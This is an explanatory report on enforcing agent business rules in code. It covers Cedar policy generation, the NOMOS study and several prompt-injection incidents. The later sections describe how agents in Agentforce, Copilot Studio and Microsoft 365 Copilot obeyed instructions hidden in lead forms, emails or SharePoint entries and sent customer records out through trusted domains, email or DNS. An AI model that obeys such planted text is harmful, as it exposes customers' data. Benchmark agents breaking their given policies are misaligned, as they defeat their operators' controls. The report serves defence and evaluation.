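A program can enforce the shop's refund limit by comparing two numbers, but it can't enforce "treat customers fairly" because nobody has defined what counts as fair. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, by Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, examines how many of an agent's rules software can enforce and whether enforcing them stops the agent from finishing its work.

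A review of 80 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely and securely found that 49 (61%) set no requirements for the agent. In one of them, AgentHarm, the agent should refuse to forge a passport, but nothing in its instructions puts safety ahead of the user's request. Another 19 (24%) give only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". Seven (9%) state rules specific enough to check against a record of the agent's actions, and the remaining five were too unclear to classify.

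Five of those seven set rules for an agent as a whole, and all five test agents with a narrow job, such as airline customer service. This is encouraging for companies, because a shop's agent, for example, also has few enough tools and tasks that someone can write rules for each.

### Six kinds of check

The researchers then judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements (74%) taken from the policies of three agents: 42 of 51 for an airline's customer-service agent, 17 of 18 for a voice assistant in a car, and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. They considered six kinds of check, illustrated here with the airline.

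| Kind of check | Airline example |
|---|---|
| Validating a tool call | Before cancelling a ticket, confirm that it belongs to this customer |
| Fixed format | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Order of calls | Block all other tools until the agent has verified the customer's identity |
| Flow of information | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
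| Confirmation by the customer | Have software, not the model, ask for a "yes" before a cancellation |
| Fixed reply | After a cancellation, show a prewritten summary instead of the model's own |

Validating tool calls was enough for about two thirds of the enforceable requirements. Adding fixed formats, confirmations and fixed replies raised the share to 95%. Only five requirements, all medical, needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information.

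The benchmarks' tools often lack even the simple checks. For example, the airline's cancellation tool lets the model cancel a flight that has already departed, and only the written policy forbids this.

A simple check can also rely too heavily on the model's input. In the paper's version of the ownership check, the model supplies both the customer's ID and the ticket number, so a model that copied the ID from the ticket would pass even if the ticket belonged to a different customer.

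### Four kinds of rule that resist checks

Hong and colleagues found four common reasons why code couldn't enforce a requirement:

- **Tone and role:** the medical assistant must stay neutral and avoid giving medical opinions.
- **Invented information:** the airline's agent must not tell customers anything that neither they nor its tools have supplied.
- **Steps in a conversation:** the agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
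- **Common sense:** the agent shouldn't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which leaves the model to decide what counts as asking.

A company can make some of these rules enforceable by changing them. The airline could split booking into stages, so that the agent can't start on the trip until it has the customer's details. Agent Script similarly lets a builder fix the order of steps. The airline could also block compensation until the customer replies with the exact word "compensation". Software can enforce that rule perfectly, but a customer who writes "I want something back for the delay" would get nothing.

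The 74% is only a rough guide for other companies. It includes a medical policy that language models wrote because that benchmark came without one. The share for the other two policies is higher, at 59 of 69 (86%). The figure also counts a rule about greetings the same as a rule about payments. The researchers consider it a lower bound because they may have overlooked ways to enforce some requirements.

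### Rules in the prompt compared with rules in code

In an experiment, the same three agents worked with and without the checks. The prompt contained the full policy in both cases. In the runs without checks, software recorded every call that a check would have refused but did not block it.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks | Significant gain? |
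|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | No (p = 0.18) |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | No (p = 1.00) |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | Yes (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the checks had no effect on task success.

With the checks on, the violation rate was zero in every test, but the design guaranteed this, as it did in LEANGUARD's test. How often the agents broke rules that were in their prompt is more informative. The true rate for GPT-5 on the airline tasks could be as high as 30%, because the researchers couldn't classify another 10% of its runs. But they also counted a violation when the agent couldn't supply a fact the check needed, such as whose ticket it was cancelling.

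The medical agent also broke rules less often when it had eight specific tools (23% of tasks) than when it could send any web request to the records system (39%). Its completion rate with those general requests was 64%, so the checks' advantage over that version was small and not significant (p = 0.27). When simulated users tried to persuade the eight-tool agent to break a rule, it did so in 62% of 50 tasks.

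Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks helped because each refused call came with an explanation, so the agent could try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result. LEANGUARD's tests showed no overall gain, so a company can't assume it will get one.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are old models by late 2026, and newer ones may break fewer rules. Each benchmark run cost about $80, which limited the number of runs, and the tests could detect only large effects. The researchers also counted only violations that software can recognise. The figures would therefore leave out an invented baggage allowance or a medical opinion, so the total number of violations was probably higher.

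### One policy sentence made precise

Suppose the shop's handbook for its human staff contains this sentence:

> Offer customers with late orders a reasonable credit, use your judgement about repeat requests, and always be kind.

An employee can work with that, but a policy engine can't. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* tells authors to state who may act, what they may do and under which conditions. As an example, it replaces transfers of a "reasonable" amount with transfers of less than $10,000. After a discussion with its managers, the shop might write:

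> The agent may issue a credit of $20 or less on an order that arrived at least one day after the promised date. It may issue only one credit per order. It should apologise kindly and never insult the customer.

This changes the policy as well as its wording. An employee could have given $30 to a customer whose wedding present came a week late, but the agent can't. Someone with authority over credits should therefore choose the numbers, rather than the programmer who writes the rule or the model that drafts it.

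The shop then chooses a control for each part:

| Part of the policy | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise kindly | Written instruction | Code can't measure kindness, and a clumsy apology does little damage |
| Never insult the customer | Toxicity filter on the reply | The breach is in the wording and can take countless forms |
| $20 or less | External policy check | The amount is in the tool call |
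| At least one day late | External policy check | Software can look up both dates |
| One credit per order | Check in the credit system | The limit has to last longer than one chat |

A company should use a software check when breaking a rule would cost money or expose data, and the necessary facts are in the tool call or a database. A filter makes sense when the harm is in the text itself and the company can tolerate some errors. Instructions can cover the remaining rules.

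The shop can also keep an enforced rule in the prompt, so that the agent doesn't promise a $50 credit that the gateway then refuses. Removing the rule would shorten the prompt, which might help the model follow its remaining instructions. Hong and colleagues mention this trade-off but didn't test it.

In Cedar, the two parts for the gateway become one rule. An interceptor fills in the field days_late from the order database.

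```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_credit",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/shop"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount <= 20 &&
  context.input.days_late >= 1
};
```

Before using the rule, the shop should write down some test requests and the decision it expects for each. The tests should cover both sides of every limit and include a few inputs that an agent working properly would not send.

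| Test request | Expected | Rule's decision |
|---|---|---|
| $20, one day late | Allow | Allow |
| $21, one day late | Deny | Deny |
| $20, on time | Deny | Deny |
| $20, one day late, from another account | Deny | Deny |
| –$50, one day late | Deny | Allow |

The last test fails because –50 is less than 20. If the credit tool accepts negative amounts, the agent could take $50 off a customer's balance. Adding the condition "context.input.amount > 0" fixes the rule.

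### Amazon's translation of prose into rules

An administrator can describe a rule in ordinary language and have AgentCore write it in Cedar. According to AWS, a language model drafts the rule, and software checks that the tools and inputs it mentions exist, using a schema built from the tools' descriptions. Cedar Analysis then translates the rule into a mathematical formula and checks it for logical errors, which guide the corrections. The administrator receives one or more drafts, along with any problems found. According to AWS's *PolicyGeneration*, she has a week to review them before they expire.

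A newer version also produces Dogwood, the language for session rules. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes four steps:

1. The system splits the document into single rules, since one sentence often contains several.
2. It sets aside the rules that Dogwood can't express.
3. It translates the others, using the names in the tools' schema.
4. It runs each draft through Dogwood's own validation software and returns any errors to the model, for a limited number of attempts.

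The administrator gets a list of rules, each next to its original sentence, and a list of the sentences the system set aside. AWS gives four reasons for setting a sentence aside. It may not concern any particular action, as with "exercise sound professional judgment". It may require the gateway to change data, for example by blacking out a Social Security number, when the gateway can only allow or refuse a call. It may need a feature the rule language lacks, such as a calendar of bank holidays. Or it may set a limit across several sessions, such as the shop's limit of one credit per order. Each of these sentences still needs another control or an employee to apply it.

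The translator also has to fill gaps in the policy. One of AWS's examples caps a bank customer's transfers at $50,000 in 12 hours but leaves unclear whether failed transfers count. The generated rule counts every attempt, the more cautious reading. AWS therefore advises policy authors to specify whether they mean attempts or completed actions, the time window, whose actions the rule counts, and whether a limit includes the stated number. If a rule about personal data gives no threshold, the translator uses a default, which is 0.2 in AWS's example, the same value that Jinno found.

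Some of the published translations need review. One sentence in the bank's policy forbids transfers unless the agent has verified the customer's identity for the same account in the past 15 minutes. The translator wrote this as a permit rule, so if the bank later adds a permit for small transfers, those transfers will go through without an identity check. A forbid rule with an exception for verified customers would have prevented this. The translator used that form for another sentence, which requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500.

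That refund rule has the same weakness as AWS's trading example, since neither requires the approval to match the amount. The translation accurately reflects the original sentence, and the bank's approval tool never receives an amount, so the bank would have to correct both its policy and its tool.

### What automated analysis can find

Cedar Analysis finds errors that people easily overlook. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule meant for gold or platinum customers requires them to be both, so it can never permit anything. In another, a discount rule covers orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which is every order.

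It can also compare an old set of rules with a new one. Suppose a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and an administrator narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule permits a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, even though the longer condition looks stricter. The comparison shows that the new set is more permissive for discounts and unchanged for refunds.

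An administrator can turn off part of this protection. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, AgentCore always checks a new rule against the schemas of all the gateways that use it. It searches for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective only when the validation setting is FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS. The sample command in AWS's guide to log-only trials uses IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS instead, so an administrator who copies it may add a rule with a logical error without noticing.

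The analysis can't check under any setting whether a rule does what the company wanted. If the shop's interceptor counted days_late from the order date instead of the promised date, almost every customer would qualify for a credit, but the Cedar rule would still be valid. AWS acknowledges that validation doesn't confirm that a policy does what its author intended, and leaves that judgement to the person responsible for it.

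### NOMOS and the errors in translated rules

AWS says its automated feedback significantly improves the accuracy of generated rules, but gives no figures. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured such errors in a system built by their own company, Corners.

NOMOS turns a written policy into rules that block tool calls. A language model reads the policy five times and links its sentences to tools and to conditions from a fixed list, such as "the customer has confirmed". Software checks every draft for defects, and NOMOS keeps a rule only if it appears in most of the five readings.

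The model drafted 79 rules from an airline's policy and 53 from a retailer's, counting repeats. The software repaired or rejected 29 of the airline drafts (37%) and seven of the retail drafts (13%) because they couldn't have worked as written. Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained at the end.

One retail draft turned an instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so. Those included the two tools it needed for authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone or used any tool. Some airline drafts required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even look up a flight. Other airline drafts tested an input that the tool doesn't have.

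The researchers also repeated the translation without the examination. Eight of the airline's 14 resulting rules and three of the retailer's five could not function. A more powerful commercial model made some of the same kinds of error, so a better translator's drafts still need to be examined.

They then tested the finished rules on simulated customer conversations. To avoid grading the rules against themselves, they counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules.

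| | Calls that broke the policy, no rules | Calls that broke the policy, with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retailer | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

These figures cover only calls that change something, such as a booking. The rates without NOMOS are far above the 2% of conversations in LEANGUARD's test, partly because many of the violations here are missing confirmations, which that test couldn't count. These rates fall to 36.8% and 13.6% if one reads the policy as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several changes that the agent has announced.

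Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged a sample of 159 calls against the same clauses as the handwritten rules and agreed with the rules only about half the time. Yu, Kim and Choi attributed 30 of the 77 disagreements to the model's factual errors and 43 to different readings of the policy.

Of the retailer's 40 remaining violations, 21 broke two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. One of these clauses limits where a refund may go. NOMOS allows any call that no rule blocks, so a failure to translate a policy sentence into a rule can go unnoticed.

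Rules can also be too broad. NOMOS turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that refused cabin upgrades, although another part of the airline's policy allows them. The handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it. The researchers found four wrongly refused upgrades when they examined individual refusals.

With the rules, the agent completed 47.6% of airline tasks, up from 39.2%, though the difference could be due to chance. The gain was statistically significant when the agent had to succeed at the same task two, three or four times in a row. The share of retail tasks completed fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be due to chance.

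Another test used an agent in the office chat program Slack, where some messages contained planted instructions. NOMOS let the agent write only to people and channels the user had named, and open only web addresses the user had given. Successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but completed tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because office requests often involve a link or channel that the agent finds by reading. A banking agent's completion rate fell much less, from 79.2% to 70.8%, because customers usually name the person they want to pay. A shop's agent that refunds the original card is probably closer to the banking case.

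The company has published the rules and test results but not the software, so outsiders can inspect the rules but can't repeat the translation.

### Trial runs without enforcement

Some wrong rules pass every automated check. In a telephone company's policy, NOMOS translated "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu, Kim and Choi caught the error by replaying recorded conversations in which the agent had completed its task without any rules in place. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

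AgentCore's log-only mode does something similar with live traffic, and an administrator can return a rule to it if enforcing the rule causes trouble.

AWS reports how often a trial rule applied and how many decisions it would have changed. The second number is more useful, because a forbid rule may apply to many calls that other rules already block. But AgentCore compares each trial rule only with the rules in force. Suppose the shop tries out a permit for refunds up to $600 together with a forbid rule for some of those refunds. The current rules already deny refunds of $500 or more, so the forbid rule will show no changed decisions for them, but it may block many of them once both rules are in force.

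A trial of the credit rule could also produce no results if no rule in force permits credits, because the gateway then leaves the credit tool off the agent's list, and the agent is unlikely to call an unlisted tool. The shop would learn more from a separate test gateway with invented orders. Log-only trials work better for new restrictions on tools that the agent already uses.

Catching rare mistakes requires a long trial. If a rule would block one legitimate call in 1,000, a trial of 500 calls has about a 61% chance of missing the problem (0.999⁵⁰⁰). With 3,000 calls, the chance falls to about 5%.

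A trial also can't show how the agent will respond to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. It might hand the customer to an employee, or it might try the same call repeatedly. The shop can find out by enforcing the rule in test conversations first.

### Retesting when a tool, rule or model changes

The shop should keep its test requests and rerun them after every change. AWS describes a way to automate this for Cedar. One folder holds requests that the rules should allow, another holds requests they should deny, and a script evaluates each request and reports any unexpected decision as a failure. The shop could store its five credit tests in these folders, including the credit of –$50 that exposed the original mistake.

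Old tests can miss problems with new features. If a developer adds an optional "bonus" field to the credit tool, the agent could issue a $20 credit with a $500 bonus. The rule would still be valid, and all five tests would still pass because none of them uses the new field. Whoever adds an input to a tool should ask whether it needs a limit and write a test for it.

A new model requires a different kind of test because, although the rules will return the same result for the same call, the model may make different calls. When Yu, Kim and Choi ran the airline test with Llama-3.3-70B and the same ten rules, the software refused 250 attempts to change something and allowed only 28. The agent still completed 46.8% of tasks, compared with 22.8% without the rules. In the shop, so many refusals could leave a long queue of customers for employees to help, which the stored Cedar tests wouldn't predict.

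## Guardrail failures in deployed products

In July 2025, the security company Noma reported to Salesforce that outsiders could make Agentforce send them a company's customer data. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10 (Çelebi, 2025, *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma “ForcedLeak” exploit*). Outsiders could exploit it without an account with the company, using only its Web-to-Lead form, a Salesforce feature that collects enquiries on a public website and saves each one as a sales lead.

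The Hacker News describes how an outsider could hide instructions in a text field on a lead form. When an employee later asked the agent to process the lead, the agent obeyed the hidden instructions along with the employee's request. It searched the company's customer records and sent the results to an outside web address.

Salesforce used a list of trusted domains to limit where data could go. But one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could have bought it for as little as $5. The check let the data through because the domain was still on the list.

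The agent also had broader access than it needed, since processing one lead doesn't require reading the others. If it had been able to open only that lead, it could have leaked little more than what the outsider had typed himself.

Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for the output of Agentforce agents. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates the enforcement to 8 September 2025, 42 days after Noma's report and 17 days before the flaw became public.

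The evidence of harm is a demonstration by Noma in which the hidden instructions told the agent to collect email addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Salesforce declined to tell The Register (2025) whether anyone had exploited the flaw, so thefts from customers are neither confirmed nor ruled out.

### Nothing toxic to detect

Noma's text contained some harmless instructions and one to collect email addresses and send them to a server. The agent's output was a set of email addresses and a web address. Neither text contained insults or threats, so a toxicity score close to 0 would have been correct for both, as it was for the polite refund.

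A prompt injection filter would at least have been designed to detect this kind of attack, though rewording can defeat it. A personal data filter could have recognised the email addresses, but a sales agent handles email addresses all day, so blocking them would also stop much of its ordinary work.

### Why a permitted list needs upkeep

A company puts a domain name on its allowlist because it trusts the organisation that owns the domain. If that organisation lets the registration lapse, a stranger can buy the domain, and the allowlist will still permit it. Noma, quoted by the trade site Salesforce Ben, explains ForcedLeak this way.

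Users soon complain when a domain is missing from the list of trusted domains, but an outdated entry can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. The risk grows with the length of the list. If a hypothetical company trusts 40 domains, and each has an independent 1% chance of lapsing in a given year, the chance that at least one lapses is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Somebody therefore has to review the list regularly, check who owns each domain, and delete those the agent no longer needs.

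According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, Salesforce customers' administrators must now add every outside domain their agents need to a trusted list, or the service may stop working properly. A shop's administrator would quickly add a parcel carrier's domain when customers couldn't open their tracking links, but she would have less reason to remember to remove it two years later, when the shop had changed carriers.

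### Two more attacks through the same form

In April 2026, Capsule Security published PipeLeak, another attack on Agentforce that began with a public lead form. This time the agent sent the data by email, so a list of trusted web addresses could not block it. The researchers showed that one form submission could make the agent retrieve and send many lead records, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

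Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the data exfiltration by email "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person to approve such emails. Capsule objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Capsule has an interest in that argument because it sells software that blocks unsafe actions automatically, but Yan's simulation did show that approval has limits.

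According to Claw Times, which cites the news site VentureBeat, Salesforce later said that it had fixed the specific scenario and turned on human confirmation by default for email actions. This secondhand report is thin evidence, but if it is right, Salesforce changed the default that Capsule had criticised.

The shop's email rule, which allows messages only to the address on the customer's order, would not work well here. The attacker fills in the lead form himself, including the email address, so a rule that checked the recipient against the lead's address would allow the theft. A session rule that forbids emails to outside addresses after the agent has opened any other lead would work better.

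The next disclosure, SalesBleed, concerned the trusted-address control that Salesforce had enforced after ForcedLeak. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, reported it to Salesforce in June 2026. Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August, and Zenity published the disclosure on 24 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, the attack again started with a Web-to-Lead form. It bypassed the control by sending data through DNS, the directory computers use to find the address behind a domain name.

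In ForcedLeak, the list contained a bad entry. In SalesBleed, the data left by a path that the control didn't cover. Toyoda and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they compared runtime controls with the paths an agent can use.

Salesforce's published fixes for all three flaws restrict how data leaves. Zenity's researchers attribute the danger to agents that combine reading text from strangers, access to sensitive records, and the ability to display links or images that contact external servers. Removing any one of the three would have stopped SalesBleed. Blocking each route out separately is harder, because the company has to find every route before an attacker does.

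Restricting an agent's access to data limits what an attacker can steal, even through a route the company hasn't found. In its demonstration, Zenity asked the agent for company names and deal sizes, but the agent could have retrieved anything its record-search tool could reach, including contacts and accounts. Limiting the tool to new leads would reduce that exposure.

### Form data, emails and a free trip in Copilot Studio

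Capsule disclosed a similar flaw, ShareLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot Studio on the same day as PipeLeak. The untrusted text came from a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and lists. The agent followed instructions in the text, collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists, and emailed them to an outsider.

Capsule found that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious but did not stop the data from being sent out. As with toxicity filters, a buyer needs to know which behaviour a platform blocks as well as which it detects.

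Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Claw Times dates Capsule's report to 24 November 2025 and the patch to 15 January 2026. It also claims that the patch didn't fully prevent data from leaving. CSO Online, which received Capsule's findings before publication, describes the flaw as patched and doesn't mention a failed fix, so the claim needs better evidence.

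*CVE-2026-21520*, MITRE's official record of ShareLeak, classifies it as command injection, the family that includes SQL injection. If David C is right that language models can't separate commands from data, Microsoft's patch may have blocked one attack route without fixing the underlying weakness.

In an earlier case, Zenity researchers made a replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio and that Microsoft had presented as an example for customers. The replica answered emails without a person checking its replies. When the researchers sent it an email with planted instructions, it replied with customer records from Salesforce. The demonstration didn't expose McKinsey's customers, since Zenity used a replica. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Microsoft patched the issue.

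In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the security company Tenable describes a test agent it built to book trips, using invented customer data. The researchers got the agent to reveal other customers' records, including credit-card details, and to change the price of a trip to $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the results to overly broad permissions and ambiguous actions.

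The $0 trip resembles the shop's polite $740 refund because the harm comes from a number the agent enters in a business system. A booking agent may need to change a date but doesn't need to set the price, so its maker could have the booking tool take the price from the company's price list and ignore any price the model supplies. Because Tenable configured the agent, its test is better evidence of how a careless maker can expose a company than of a defect in Microsoft's software.

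One flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate Microsoft assistant for employees, adds to the problem with trusted addresses. *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Infosecurity Magazine, 3 December 2026) describes how researchers at Cato AI Labs used emails to make the assistant leak confidential data despite Microsoft's protection against prompt injection. In one attack, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, passed the data to an outsider by fetching an image address that contained it. Trusting a service that forwards requests can mean trusting every address it will forward them to. Microsoft patched all three flaws, and Cato said it knew of no affected customers.

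### Password resets on Instagram

Instagram's High Touch Support, an AI-assisted chat, let people who had lost access to an account ask for a password reset link. From 17 April to 31 May 2026, it sent reset links to email addresses unconnected to the account, and criminals exploited this flaw on real accounts. Gizmodo reported the dates from a filing that Meta, Instagram's owner, made in Maine.

In a letter titled *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that its system didn't properly verify that the address a person gave matched the one on the account. The shop's email rule makes this kind of comparison when it checks the recipient against the order. The same check would have worked on Instagram because the account's address was on file before the conversation began.

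Meta says that the AI tool worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate part of the code. The programmer Willison (2026) blames the decision to connect a support chatbot to account recovery in a way that let a single request take over an account. The two views are compatible, since the agent was given the power to start a password reset and the software that should have limited this power let the requests through.

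A text filter would have been little use, because an honest user who was locked out would have written almost the same message as the attackers. The tool was meant to take requests for reset links, so the attackers didn't need to disguise theirs.

*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents showing that an attack on Instagram affected about 34,000 accounts and breached 20,000 of them. More than 3,500 accounts lost their user names. The attackers posted political messages on the dormant account of Barack Obama's White House and the account of a senior Space Force official.

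According to SecurityWeek, Meta's official total is 20,225 accounts. In each case, someone reset the password through the tool, two-factor authentication was off, and an unauthorised person probably logged in. Meta calls this an upper bound because some of those people may have been the owners. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, protected its users without the agent's involvement and may account for part of the gap between 34,000 and 20,000.

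Meta told the attorney general that it had disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it identified the attack. It also required affected users to verify their identity and choose new passwords, and promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool. The internal documents describe a narrower response, in which Meta paused one experiment with a password chat and left its other AI products running. The tool and the experiment may be the same.

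Meta also says that its support agents helped increase the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% last year. A company that removed every powerful action from its support agent would lose benefits like this, whereas an address check would have kept most of them. Meta built this tool itself, so the incident is evidence about agents with account access in general, but it provides little evidence about the quality of Agentforce, AgentCore or Copilot Studio.

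### Air Canada's polite mistake

Chatbots could cause losses even before they could use tools. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered Air Canada to pay the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees.

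The chatbot answered politely and made no tool call that a gateway could have blocked. A check against the airline's policy page might have caught the error, and a prewritten answer about bereavement fares would have avoided it. The conversation took place in 2022, and the tribunal received no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

### Who finds the flaws

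Most of the evidence on commercial platforms comes from companies that sell protection for them.

| Case | Who found it | What the finder sells | Known harm to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Noma | A security platform for AI agents | Salesforce declined to say |
| PipeLeak | Capsule | Software that controls agents' actions | None in the published accounts |
| ShareLeak | Capsule | Software that controls agents' actions | None that Microsoft lists |
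| SalesBleed | Zenity | Security software for AI agents | None in the published accounts |
| $0 trip | Tenable | Security software | None, as the data was invented |
| Instagram | Criminals | – | Up to 20,225 accounts entered |

Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) shows that research and sales can be closely tied. Capsule announced its funding, its product and both flaws at the same time. Noma published ForcedLeak shortly after raising $100 million.

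Salesforce and Microsoft changed their products in response to these findings, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. But security companies have reason to study the problems their products address and to describe them dramatically. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive distrust of security researchers' reports because so many exaggerate, but calls Zenity's report on the McKinsey replica sobering.

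Severity scores need similar care because they measure how easy an attack is and how much damage it could do, not how often it happens. ShareLeak scores 7.5 out of 10, and Microsoft rates it "Critical" on its own scale. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists both ratings, Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw, and a forecast of a 1.4% chance of exploitation within 30 days.

Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them. In June 2026, the security company Varonis called a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot critical, while Microsoft gave it a medium score of 6.5 because the victim had to click a link, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). Noma likewise rated its own finding, ForcedLeak, at 9.4, so that score can't show that ForcedLeak was worse than ShareLeak, which Microsoft scored.

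### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

Failure rates for these platforms cannot be calculated because both the number of failures and the number of opportunities for failure are missing. A company may never notice a leak like ForcedLeak, because the data goes to an address its own software trusts, and if it does notice, it may not tell the public. To count the opportunities for failure, vendors would have to publish how many agents read outside text, and how often.

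Suppose researchers publish four flaws that each exposed one customer of a platform with 100,000 agents, and one flaw that exposed one customer of a platform with 500. The larger platform has four times as many incidents, but an agent on the smaller one was 50 times as likely to be involved. Researchers also tend to examine popular products, so a platform with no published flaws may be well protected or may have attracted little attention.

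Incident databases can also make it harder to tell whether an attack caused harm. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents that covers ShareLeak and PipeLeak. The headline suggests that customers lost data, but the underlying accounts describe demonstrations by researchers. Counting such entries as thefts would overstate the known harm.

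Scores for whole platforms can also rely on secondhand evidence. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a risk assessment by the security company Adversa AI, concludes from other researchers' findings that Copilot Studio can leak data despite its documented protections. The assessment is a useful summary of known attacks but includes no new tests of the platform, so any part based on a wrong or outdated finding is also wrong or outdated.

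The components of these agents have been measured better than the complete products. Chua and colleagues tested Bedrock's filter, and Huang and colleagues tested language models in simulated companies. Neither team ran a complete agent on Agentforce, Copilot Studio or AgentCore with its filters, permissions and approvals switched on. A fair comparison would give each platform the same tasks, business rules and attacks, and count refused legitimate requests as well as forbidden actions. It would also need to report results for the default settings separately from those for a careful configuration, since the disputes over PipeLeak and Tenable's $0 trip both depend on what the customer had switched on.
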